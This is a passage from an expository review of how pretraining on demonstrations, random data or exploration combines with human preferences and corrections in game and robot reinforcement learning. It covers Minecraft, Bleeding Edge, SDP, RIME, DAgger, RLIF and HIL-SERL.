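A program supplied the reward in these experiments, so they don't measure how many human judgements pretraining saves. But a person would have had little to compare in the behaviour of the agent with random weights, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

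### How later training erases skills

The web videos showed players smelting iron in furnaces. During reinforcement learning, an agent has to master several earlier steps before it reaches a furnace, so it gets no practice at smelting until then. Meanwhile, the updates that improve its wood-chopping also change the network weights that store its other skills. By the time it could use a furnace, it may have lost the ability to smelt, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

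Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed that forgetting can cancel the entire benefit of pretraining. Their simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push another object around a wall. The pretrained policy could already do the last two tasks but not the first two. While learning the first two, it forgot the last two, and overall it did no better than a policy trained from scratch.

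Forgetting can also start from small errors in cloning. In NetHack, a game set in a many-level dungeon, researchers began with a policy cloned from 115 billion moves by a scripted program. The program explored deep into the dungeon, but its imperfect copy rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning then trained the copy mostly on that level, and its score fell.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, here between the new policy π and the pretrained policy π₀. In a situation s, the penalty is

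Σ over a of π₀(a|s) × ln[π₀(a|s) / π(a|s)]

Suppose the pretrained policy, standing at a furnace, smelts iron 10% of the time. If the new policy does the same, the penalty is zero. If its probability of smelting drops to 0.1%, the penalty is 0.37, and at 0.001% it is 0.83. The penalty therefore protects even skills the agent rarely uses. Without it, the Minecraft agent stalled after 100,000 of 1.3 million episodes and never got beyond crafting tables.

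The penalty's effect depends heavily on which situations it covers. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues got the best results by applying it to the situations the agent was currently visiting, and the score rose from about 5,000 to more than 10,000. For the robot arm, this version failed completely because it also held the agent to its useless behaviour in the first two jobs. The arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time when the penalty was applied to stored situations from pretraining instead.

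*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that penalties computed on the new task's inputs prevent forgetting only if those inputs are close enough to the old ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's KL distance from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. Training on the model's own outputs moved it less than supervised fine-tuning did, for the same performance on the new task. Training only a small set of added weights also limits the change, and this reduced forgetting in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

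### Three jump pads in *Bleeding Edge*

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on broad recordings of human play, then on chosen demonstrations, and then on preferences. They used *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game in which players start at one of four points on a small island. Players run for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which launch them onto the main island. People use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the one they picked. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached a pad.

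The broad dataset was 9,875 hours of unfiltered play from 8,788 matches. A policy cloned from it reached a pad in 56% of test runs. Fine-tuning it on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, raised this to 89%. To measure the effect of the broad dataset, the researchers trained an identical network on the 300 runs alone. It reached a pad in about 80% of test runs and spread its runs less evenly across the pads than the fine-tuned agent did.

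Part of the pretrained agent's lower failure rate seems to come from its ability to recover from mistakes. Agents of both kinds sometimes missed a pad and hit the wall behind it. The pretrained agent could turn around and go back to the pad, although none of the 300 chosen runs included such a mistake. The agent without pretraining kept running into the wall. Jelley and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

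For the preference stage, a simulated teacher ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, runs that reached another pad next, and runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, it preferred shorter runs. After training on about 100 comparisons, a reward model that used the pretrained and fine-tuned agent's internal representation of the screen correctly predicted more than 90% of new preferences. The paper estimates that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

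A reward model that used random projections of the image did worse. For the right-hand pad, its accuracy fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew. About 84% of the successful runs to that pad began at the same point, so the model may have learned to reward that starting point instead of the destination.

Reinforcement learning then ran for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play. The agent learned to reach the left pad consistently, but when the goal was the right pad, it succeeded only about 40% of the time. The 300 demonstrations had narrowed its behaviour too much. Half of all episodes began at starting points on the right-hand side, but only 1% of the agent's earlier runs to the right pad had begun there. In episodes that began there, the agent almost never earned the full reward.

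Without fine-tuning on the 300 runs, the broad agent learned the two directions more evenly but more slowly, and ended with a lower success rate. The researchers got better results by keeping the fine-tuned agent and adding another round of cloning. They used the reward model to pick the best 20% of the agent's own runs, trained the agent to copy them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The agent then reached either pad nearly every time.

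Jelley and colleagues also put the agent without broad pretraining through the preference stage. The pretrained agent learned to go left significantly better than this agent, but learned to go right less well. The broad recordings therefore appear to have caused negative transfer for going right, though the results varied a lot between runs. Jelley and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained agent's lack of variety after fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that the behavior of the agent without pretraining varied even less.

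This comparison used 500,000 simulated preferences, far more than people would provide. Jelley and colleagues expect pretrained agents' performance to fall less when there are fewer preferences. Before preference training, more than 30% of the pretrained agent's runs reached the left pad, compared with fewer than 10% for the agent without pretraining, so a person would have to watch many more of the latter's runs to find enough good examples.

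### Minecraft tasks that only people could judge

The MineRL BASALT competitions replaced the simulated teacher with human judges. Teams built agents for four Minecraft tasks that had no score: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals, and building a house in the style of a village. The judges watched videos of two agents and chose the one that did the task better. When the organisers retrained the leading entries to check them, each entry could use up to ten hours of human feedback.

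Entrants in the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition had demonstrations but no pretrained Minecraft model. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the third-placed team, NotYourRL, adapted the method of Ibarz and colleagues. The team ran out of time to collect human comparisons, so it used a program to generate them. The program always ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these labels correctly, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the agent trained only by imitation. A reward model can predict such labels correctly by detecting who is playing, without learning to judge how well a task such as making a waterfall was done.

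In 2022, the organisers supplied the VPT model, more than 600 hours of demonstrations, and a baseline that fine-tuned the model on those demonstrations. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the results. These are some of the average scores, which are relative to the other entries:

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
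| GoUp (first place) | scripts, image detectors and a fine-tuned VPT model | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | copying actions from the most similar demonstration | 0.13 |
| Baseline | VPT model fine-tuned on demonstrations | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | imitation combined with human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | imitation, then a reward model based on preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

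KAIROS and KABasalt were the two prize-winning teams that built their methods around preference comparisons, and neither beat fine-tuned imitation on average. Both did slightly better than it at building houses and worse at penning animals. The judges called about 44% of the comparisons on those two tasks a draw, so small differences mean little.

Human knowledge helped more in other forms. GoUp labelled about 26,000 images to train its detectors and wrote scripts for the steps of building a house. It used the VPT model mainly to move around.

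The competition is weak evidence against preference feedback, because the teams differed in much more than their use of it. KABasalt, for instance, spent much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together. No entry used the same feedback without the VPT model, so we can't tell from the results whether pretraining made the feedback more useful. The results do suggest that pretraining taught general skills. Milani and colleagues note that all the 2022 solutions could navigate the game world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

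### Narrowing a broad policy

Recordings of many players include mistakes and recoveries from them, so a policy cloned from the recordings learns something about how to act in unusual situations. The players also had different goals, and the cloned policy reproduces that mixture. In a game with three jump pads, for example, it spreads its probability over all three even when people want it to use only one. Feedback then has to shift the probability towards the behaviour people want.

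How easily feedback can reinforce a behaviour depends on how often the agent already produces it. Jelley and colleagues updated their agent after every 16 episodes. If the agent does the right thing in 30% of episodes, each batch contains about five successes to reinforce. At 1%, about six in seven batches contain none. Narrowing the policy with chosen demonstrations therefore helps when it makes the desired behaviour more common, as the early-game videos did in Minecraft. It harms later learning when it removes behaviour the agent will need, such as running to the right-hand pad from the right-hand starting points.

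Training on preferences can also discourage behaviour, which copying good examples does only indirectly. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, tested this on two pretrained Minecraft policies, GROOT and STEVE-1. For each task they collected the policy's 180 best and 180 worst runs, judged in most tasks by the game's own reward. They then kept the policy's weights fixed and adjusted only the 512 numbers that represent its goal.

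Training on preferences between runs raised GROOT's success rate at mining obsidian from 42% to 57%, while copying only the best runs lowered it to 18%. Zhao and colleagues argue that copying gives the policy no explicit signal to avoid its most common bad behaviors. Averaged over 17 tasks, preference training improved GROOT's results by 72% relative to its starting level. But it didn't help STEVE-1 in two tasks where that agent had never succeeded, because there were no good runs to prefer.

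Changing less of the policy also preserved more of its general skill. When the researchers used the same preferences to retrain all 86 million weights, success at mining obsidian reached 62% in the training scenes. In unfamiliar scenes it reached only 6%, compared with 8% when they adjusted only the goal and 4% for the original policy. Full retraining did worse than goal tuning in unfamiliar scenes on all six tasks where they compared the two.

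### More games and other screens

Researchers have since applied the idea behind VPT to ordinary computer use. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) inferred clicks and key presses from 39,000 YouTube videos. Pretraining on this data raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trained its inverse dynamics model on more than 600,000 steps of web browsing and used it to turn online videos into examples. Showing these examples to existing models as they worked improved their OSWorld results by up to three percentage points.

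Some work on game agents has scaled up pretraining, while other work has tried to use less human play. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, pretrained a single agent on more than 500 billion tokens of game, computer and other data, and roughly doubled the previous best success rate on open-ended Minecraft tasks. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) trained a video planner on 3,000 hours of Minecraft, then used 140 hours of online play to train a separate model that turns video into key presses. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) replaced recordings of people with 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations.

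*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison with training from scratch. The researchers collected videos in which players display their controller inputs on screen, so a network could extract the actions. The raw footage contained so much idle time that the agent learned to do nothing too often, so the researchers kept only the segments in which players were active at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

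They then left one game out of pretraining and fine-tuned the agent on recordings of that game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings, with the same amount of compute. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, the pretrained agent's success was 52% higher in combat and 25% higher in navigation than that of the network trained from scratch, but only 5% higher on tasks specific to that game. Across different amounts of data, the average gain was 25% in the role-playing game and 10% in a top-down dungeon game, whose style and rules were less common in the pretraining videos.

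## Simulated robots whose reward model is pretrained on random behaviour

The game recordings contained at least some competent play, so an agent could learn by copying them. Logs of a simulated robot moving at random contain almost nothing worth copying, but they take no human time to produce. Muslimani and Taylor's Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP) uses such logs to pretrain the reward model instead of the policy.

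### Two phases before the first comparison

SDP begins with 50,000 steps of random movement. Each step records the robot's situation and the action it took, but no reward. A program labels every step with the lowest reward the task allows, which is zero in these tasks. The reward model then trains on these labels by regression, reducing the squared difference between its score for each step and zero.

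In the next phase, which lasts 20,000 steps in the locomotion tasks, the random steps go into the agent's replay buffer and the agent starts to act in the simulator. It trains on the random steps and on its own new ones, which the pretrained reward model scores, and its behaviour changes as a result. Only the new steps enter the pool from which a program later draws clips for comparison, so the teacher doesn't use any of the feedback budget on the original random movements, which the zero labels already cover.

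After pretraining, the reward model trains on comparisons, as in ordinary preference learning. Each time it changes, it rescores everything in the replay buffer, including the random steps. When Muslimani and Taylor kept the rewards for the random steps at zero throughout training, a simulated walker performed worse, probably because the errors in those labels persisted.

### Why wrong labels can help

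Some random movements are better than others, so labelling them all zero is wrong. Whether these labels help anyway depends on how wrong the reward model would have been without them. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance, where bias is the average error and variance measures how much the estimate varies around its own average.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a random step has a true reward of 0.05. An untrained network's score for that step depends on its random starting weights. If the scores from many untrained networks average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.3, their bias is zero and their expected squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. A pretrained network scores the step close to zero whatever its starting weights. Its bias is about 0.05 and its variance is almost zero, so its expected squared error is about 0.0025, 36 times smaller.

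With these numbers, a label of zero is more accurate than the untrained network's prediction for any step worth less than 0.3. For a step worth 0.9, the label's squared error is 0.81, nine times the untrained network's.

The true rewards of the random steps were mostly below that line, which is the safe side. In Cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot has to run, no random step earned more than 0.007. In Walker-walk, the highest reward was 0.29. In Quadruped-walk, however, some random steps earned nearly the maximum reward of 1.

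### Results in nine tasks

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing algorithms in four locomotion tasks and five robot-arm tasks, which makes 36 comparisons. The oldest algorithm, PEBBLE, encourages exploration before feedback begins by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The other three build on PEBBLE. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for exploring where several reward networks disagree, SURF uses the reward model's confident predictions to label extra pairs, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates perform.

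A simulated teacher compared 50-step clips. Each setting had five runs, and a gain counted as significant if either final performance or area under the learning curve improved at the 5% level. The table shows PEBBLE's final performance, with average returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the arm. The last column covers all four algorithms.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP | Algorithms with a significant gain |
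|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 | 4 of 4 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 | 4 of 4 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 | 1 of 4 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 | 3 of 4 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% | 4 of 4 |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% | 2 of 4 |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 80% | 1 of 4 |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% | 3 of 4 |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 54% | 1 of 4 |

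SDP produced a statistically significant gain in 23 of the 36 comparisons. With two tests for each comparison, about four of the 72 tests would be significant by chance if SDP had no effect, so luck doesn't explain the result. Cheetah-run had less room for improvement, since the four algorithms scored between 583 and 728 without SDP and an agent trained on the true reward scored 794.

None of the 36 comparisons showed significant harm, but some harm could have gone undetected. SDP lowered average final performance in three comparisons. The largest drop was in Door-lock with RUNE, from 62% to 40%, and both figures have margins of error of about 30 points. Five runs are too few to distinguish a drop of that size from noise. The published p-values also match one-sided tests for improvement, although none is high enough that a test for harm would have been significant.

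(In Door-unlock, the p-values for RUNE and SURF appear to be the wrong way round, both for final performance and for the area under the learning curve. RUNE's rise in success from 26% to 36% counts as significant, for example, and SURF's rise from 20% to 80% does not. Swapping both pairs leaves the total at 23.)

The unmodified algorithms also had the data from random movements, but without the zero labels, so these gains come from how SDP labels and uses the data rather than from having it.

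SDP helped even more when the simulated teacher rated single clips with a number. With 100 ratings, SDP raised the return in Walker-walk from 363 to 931, close to the 961 that an agent reached with the true reward. In Cheetah-run, 60 ratings were enough to match the agent trained on the true reward. One likely reason is that ratings and zero labels are both numbers on the reward scale, so the reward model fits both by regression, while comparisons require a different training formula.

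### Which parts of the method matter

Pretraining only the reward model, or only giving the random steps to the agent, did worse than doing both in the tasks where Muslimani and Taylor compared them.

The idea of labelling unlabelled data with zero reward comes from *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studied agents that learn entirely from stored data. It found that these labels were surprisingly effective, and showed that weighting the stored data differently could reduce the bias they introduce. The method puts the labelled steps straight into the replay buffer without pretraining a reward model. When Muslimani and Taylor followed it with preference learning in Walker-walk, the agent averaged 104, compared with 490 for SDP and 174 for PEBBLE alone.

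The reward model seems to learn something from pretraining about the particular situations that a randomly moving robot gets into, rather than benefiting only from starting with scores near zero. When the researchers replaced the random movements with 50,000 made-up inputs, each a list of random numbers, and again trained the reward model to output zero, final performance was significantly worse. Performance was also much worse when they set all the network's weights to zero, but that test is less informative because networks that start this way are hard to train.

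Performance rose as the amount of random data increased from 5,000 steps to 15,000 and then 50,000. SDP also kept its advantage with 60, 100 and 200 feedback labels in Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, and when the simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Data from a related task can also work. Muslimani and Taylor took 50,000 steps from a walker that was partway through learning to stand, labelled them with zero reward and used them to teach walking. They did the same with a four-legged robot (from walking to running) and with the arm (from opening a drawer to opening a door). The tasks in each pair differed only in their rewards, so random movement would have been identical in both. They therefore used partly trained policies, which scored about 15% to 20% of a fully trained policy's score on the same task. SDP outperformed PEBBLE in two of the three cases.

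### Sixteen human teachers

Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 people, after their survey had found that only about half of preference-learning studies involve outside participants. Seven people taught a simulated pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 comparisons each. The researchers found this task too simple and added Cartpole-swingup, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. Twelve people taught this second task, using 48 comparisons each, and three of the 16 did both. Each person trained one agent in a session of 60 to 90 minutes.

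In Cartpole-swingup, the agents reached an average return of 649 when their teachers had no background in computer science and 614 when they did. With the same number of comparisons from the simulated teacher, PEBBLE averaged 534 with SDP and 226 without it. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but the results give no sign that human feedback was less useful to a pretrained agent than simulated feedback.

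There was reason to expect a problem, since people in Metcalf and colleagues' study judged poorly once all the clips showed good behaviour. Swinging up a pole may be easier to judge than walking. The participants also had detailed advice on ranking bad clips, such as preferring the one in which the pole swings higher and marking down a pole that spins in full circles.

The pendulum results varied much more. Agents averaged 642 with teachers from computer science and 328 with the others, with a margin of error of 408 on the lower figure. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference by background, gender, age or education, but with seven or twelve people split into two groups, they could have detected only a very large difference.

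### When the stored behaviour is partly good

SDP depends on the stored behaviour being bad. Muslimani and Taylor define suitable data as clips in which every step earns close to the minimum reward. Nobody can check this without knowing the true reward, so the developer has to judge the data by its source. Random movement is usually a safe choice.

An experiment in the appendix tests SDP when that judgement is badly wrong. The researchers took movements from a fully trained agent in Cheetah-run, labelled them with zero reward and ran SDP as before. The method failed because the reward model had learned to give low scores to the behaviour that the simulated teacher would later prefer.

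Most real logs lie between these extremes. A robot arm that fails to open a drawer may still have reached for the handle correctly, and labelling the whole attempt zero trains the reward model to treat that reach as worthless. Adding more failed attempts labelled this way strengthens the bias because the error is systematic.

The earlier example suggests that zero labels could do harm even when few of the stored steps are good. If good steps are worth 0.9 and the rest 0.05, the average squared error of the zero labels exceeds the untrained network's 0.09 once about 11% of the steps are good. This may understate the damage, because the error falls mostly on the behaviour that the agent most needs to find.

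The experiments give only indirect evidence about prior data that mixes good and bad behaviour. In Quadruped-walk, some of the random steps were good, and SDP still helped three of the four algorithms. The partly trained policies from related tasks must also have behaved usefully at times, since a robot has to stand before it can walk. Later comparisons can correct a moderate number of wrong labels, because by then the reward model no longer trains on the zero-reward labels.

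In most tasks, the researchers also gave a label of zero to the steps PEBBLE had collected by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The exceptions were Walker-walk and the preference experiments on Quadruped-walk, the two tasks in which random movement sometimes earned a noticeable reward.

Ranking the recordings in logs of mixed quality, as T-REX did in Atari, preserves the difference between good and bad attempts. Ranking takes some human time, unlike using zero labels.

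### Wrong comparisons and the switch to feedback

The wrong labels in SDP are in the prior data. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied wrong labels in the feedback stage and found that they can destroy what an agent learned before that stage.

They built on PEBBLE, whose exploration reward for a situation s is

r(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among the situations visited so far)

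PEBBLE's exploration reward is higher for situations far from anything the agent has seen, so the agent learns to move in varied ways. When feedback begins, PEBBLE replaces this reward with a reward model trained on only a handful of comparisons. It keeps the policy but resets the Q-network, which estimates the Q-values.

Cheng and colleagues observed a sharp drop in performance at this switch in Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk when 30% of the comparisons were wrong. The new Q-network learns from a poor reward model and then misdirects the policy, which loses the skills it gained by exploring. If the reward model is wrong by δ per step on average, the Q-values can be wrong by as much as δ/(1 − γ) on average, where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before it. With γ at the usual 0.99, an average error of 0.05 per step can grow to an average error of 5 in the Q-values.

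The remedy was to train the reward model during exploration as well, to predict the exploration reward rescaled to between −1 and 1. The policy, Q-network and reward model are therefore consistent at the switch, and the agent can keep all three. With this warm start, the agent's performance dropped less and recovered faster.

RIME also needs the warm start for its filter, which removes suspicious comparisons. The filter takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the teacher's answer in each comparison. If the result is above a threshold, the reward model doesn't train on that comparison. But if it is above 6.9, meaning the reward model gave the teacher's answer a probability below 0.1%, the filter reverses the answer and uses it.

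The threshold for discarding comparisons adjusts during training. In Walker-walk it settled at 0.97, after which training discarded any answer to which the reward model gave a probability below about 38%. This works only if the reward model is usually right. An untrained reward model would discard correct answers and keep wrong ones, and then learn from those it kept.

The table shows what the two parts contributed over five runs. Walker-walk used 500 comparisons at the lower error rate and 1,000 at the higher. Button-press, in which a robot arm pushes a button, used 10,000 and 20,000.

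| Method | Walker-walk, 10% wrong | Walker-walk, 30% wrong | Button-press, 10% wrong | Button-press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| With warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| With filter only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| With both (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

In Walker-walk, where comparisons were scarce, neither the filter nor the warm start helped much alone when 30% of the answers were wrong, but together they added 310 points. At the lower error rate, the filter without a warm start did slightly worse than PEBBLE, though the difference is within the noise. In Button-press, the filter accounted for most of the improvement. With thousands of comparisons, the reward model can probably become good enough to guide the filter without a warm start.

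Prior data therefore mattered most where human feedback was limited. RIME still performed poorly at high error rates. With 10,000 comparisons at a 45% error rate, the walker failed, reaching a return of only 313. At 40%, raising the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 10,000 improved its return only from 498 to 555. The walker reached 741 with 1,000 comparisons at a 30% error rate, even though these could in principle carry less than half as much information as the 10,000 at 40%. Random errors average out in theory, but a learner that filters comparisons by its own predictions can't take full advantage of this.

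RIME did better with real people. Five students from unrelated fields taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, each giving 100 comparisons, which took about five minutes of labelling. Their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward function on nearly 40% of the pairs, yet with RIME the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. Agents trained with PEBBLE did significantly worse. The students did not know which algorithm had produced which clips. Their errors probably fell mostly on pairs of similar clips, where Li and colleagues found that mistakes do less harm. Some of the disagreements may reflect a different idea of a good backflip rather than errors.

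### Two opposite labels for exploration

SDP and RIME both pretrain the reward model without human labels, but in nearly opposite ways. In most tasks, SDP labels exploratory movement as worthless, while RIME gives the most unusual exploratory movements the highest scores, even though novelty has little to do with walking or pressing a button. Since both methods help, part of the benefit may come just from having a reward model that doesn't give the agent arbitrary scores when feedback begins. But SDP fails with made-up inputs, which suggests that the content of the data matters too.

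However, a pretrained reward model does not always learn well from later feedback. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model on demonstrations by regression, then continued training it on comparisons. Performance levelled off early. When the training formula changed, the gradient, which determines how much each update changes the network, fell to almost zero and the reward model stopped learning. Performance was much better when the researchers kept the reward learned from demonstrations and trained a separate network on comparisons to correct it. SDP makes a similar change of formula when it moves from zero labels to comparisons, but not when it moves to ratings, where its gains were larger.

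More recent methods differ in how they handle the switch. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), like PEBBLE, has the agent explore without training a reward model. *SPEAR* (2026) starts with a rough reward function, written by a vision-language model, that rewards a robot arm for approaching and touching the right object. Meanwhile, the reward model learns from comparisons. The agent switches to the reward model only after the agent's score on the rough reward has stopped improving for a set number of episodes.

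## Robots pretrained on demonstrations and then corrected by people

When a person compares two clips of a robot, the robot can learn which attempt was better, but not what it should have done instead. A person can show it what to do by taking the controls when it is about to fail, steering for a few seconds and handing control back. This correction is another demonstration, but unlike most prior data, it starts from a situation that the robot's own actions led to.

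### How small errors compound

A cloned policy learns what the expert did in the situations the expert met. Suppose a robot learns to push a plug into a socket from demonstrations in which the plug is always straight. If the robot then tilts the plug slightly, its next movement is a guess, because no demonstration shows a tilted plug. A bad guess takes it further from the data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how much this drift can cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation the expert would meet. Then

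cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with an average probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may incur the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, of which there can be up to T. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound on the extra loss is 10. Some tasks can come close to this bound. Because ε is an average over all the steps, the errors may all fall on the first one, which gives a 10% chance of a total loss of 100.

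Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then acts by itself. The expert records what they would have done in each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, this produces a policy with few errors in the situations it actually reaches. If its error rate there is ε, the bound becomes

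cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If mistakes are easy to recover from, u is about 1, and the extra cost in the same example is at most 0.1. If a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. The hundredfold improvement is also a best case because the two bounds measure ε in different situations, and a policy may well make more errors in situations it creates than on the expert's own route.

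Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space. Extra laps by a human expert did not make the cloned driver fall off less often, because the laps were all very similar and did little to help it learn to recover from mistakes. With one lap of corrections per round, DAgger's driver almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free.

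Adding more prior data of the same kind barely helped in these games. Even a large set of clean demonstrations lacks the mistakes and recoveries found in the broad *Bleeding Edge* recordings.

### Learning from the decision to take over

It is awkward for a person to name the right action while a policy controls a moving robot. In HG-DAgger, a later version of DAgger, the person watches and takes control when the robot does badly. The policy learns to copy those corrections, so the method works only if they are good.

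*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid the situation. RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and trains the policy by reinforcement learning to avoid takeovers.

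The starting demonstrations also get a reward of 0 at every step. Zero was the lowest reward in SDP, but here it is the highest, so the demonstrations count as behaviour that nobody needed to interrupt.

Luo and colleagues tested how skilled the person needs to be by using simulated experts of different quality in three tasks: a robot hand turning a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The expert nearly always took over when a separate value function gave the expert's action a value more than about 3% above that of the robot's action. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert, and the last column shows the scores of a policy cloned from the starting demonstrations with no corrections.

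| Task | Intervening expert | RLIF | HG-DAgger | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 60 | 54 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 45 | 44 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 41 | 65 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF lost little when the expert was poor, except with the pen, while HG-DAgger lost most of its performance. In four of the nine rows, HG-DAgger did worse than cloning alone. The starting demonstrations came from expert policies, so in these cases the feedback damaged what good prior data had taught. (RLIF did not win every comparison. When the best expert took over at random moments for 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger reached 113 in the walker task.)

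RLIF depends heavily on when the expert takes over. With the weakest expert taking over at random, the walker scored 19 instead of 103. Its score also fell when the value function used to decide when to take over came from a policy that scored only 10, to 34 with the weakest expert and 79 with the best, although the runs with the best expert varied widely. Someone who steers badly but can tell when the robot is going wrong therefore seems more useful to RLIF than a skilled driver with poor judgement. Bad drivers with good judgement are probably common, but if the pattern Metcalf and colleagues found holds here, their takeovers will become less informative late in training.

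It is harder to tell how much the starting demonstrations help. On a real robot arm, RLIF began with five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. It still learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, succeeding in all 20 trials, and it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. So good demonstrations are not essential. However, Luo and colleagues did not vary the quality of the starting data within a task or test RLIF without it.

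The starting data may matter more in the simulated results than it appears from the table. A policy that copied the weakest expert exactly would rarely trigger a takeover under the study's rule, so takeovers alone don't obviously explain how the walker ended up five times better than that expert. The expert demonstrations, which all had the highest possible reward, may explain part of the difference.

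### Twenty demonstrations and a few hours of practice

The same research group at Berkeley then built HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with a direct signal of success (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). An operator first steers the arm through good and bad attempts for about five minutes, and a network learns from the images to recognise a finished task. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

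After that, the arm practises and earns a reward whenever the network recognises success. The operator takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, often at first and less as it improves. Half of every training batch comes from stored demonstrations and corrections and the other half from the robot's practice, so a small amount of human steering keeps a large influence throughout training. Luo and colleagues advise operators not to steer all the way to success early on, because the value function then overestimates how well the arm is doing and training becomes unstable.

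The robot arms learned to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf, fit part of a car dashboard and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. They succeeded in all 100 trials of each task and all ten trials of the complete shelf. With 100 successes in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Training took one to two and a half hours per task, except for threading a timing belt onto pulleys, which took six.

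Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. In most tasks, this baseline was HG-DAgger, with as many demonstrations and practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of human takeovers. It succeeded 95% of the time at clipping a cable into place but only 2% of the time with the timing belt. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. Its learning algorithm gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner, whereas imitation learning does not reward a policy for working faster than its teacher.

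In three of the tasks, the researchers also tested what happens with less human input.

| Task | Cloning 200 demonstrations | Practice with no demonstrations or corrections | Practice with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 12% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Car dashboard | 35% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded, presumably because it almost never finished a task by chance and so had no reward to learn from. Demonstrations and practice were enough for flipping an object, a quick movement that an operator can hardly correct midway. Without corrections, they failed on the dashboard task, where two arms have to grip a part together and line up several pins. Even with about ten times the usual number of demonstrations, practice without corrections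 did worse on that task than plain behavior cloning.

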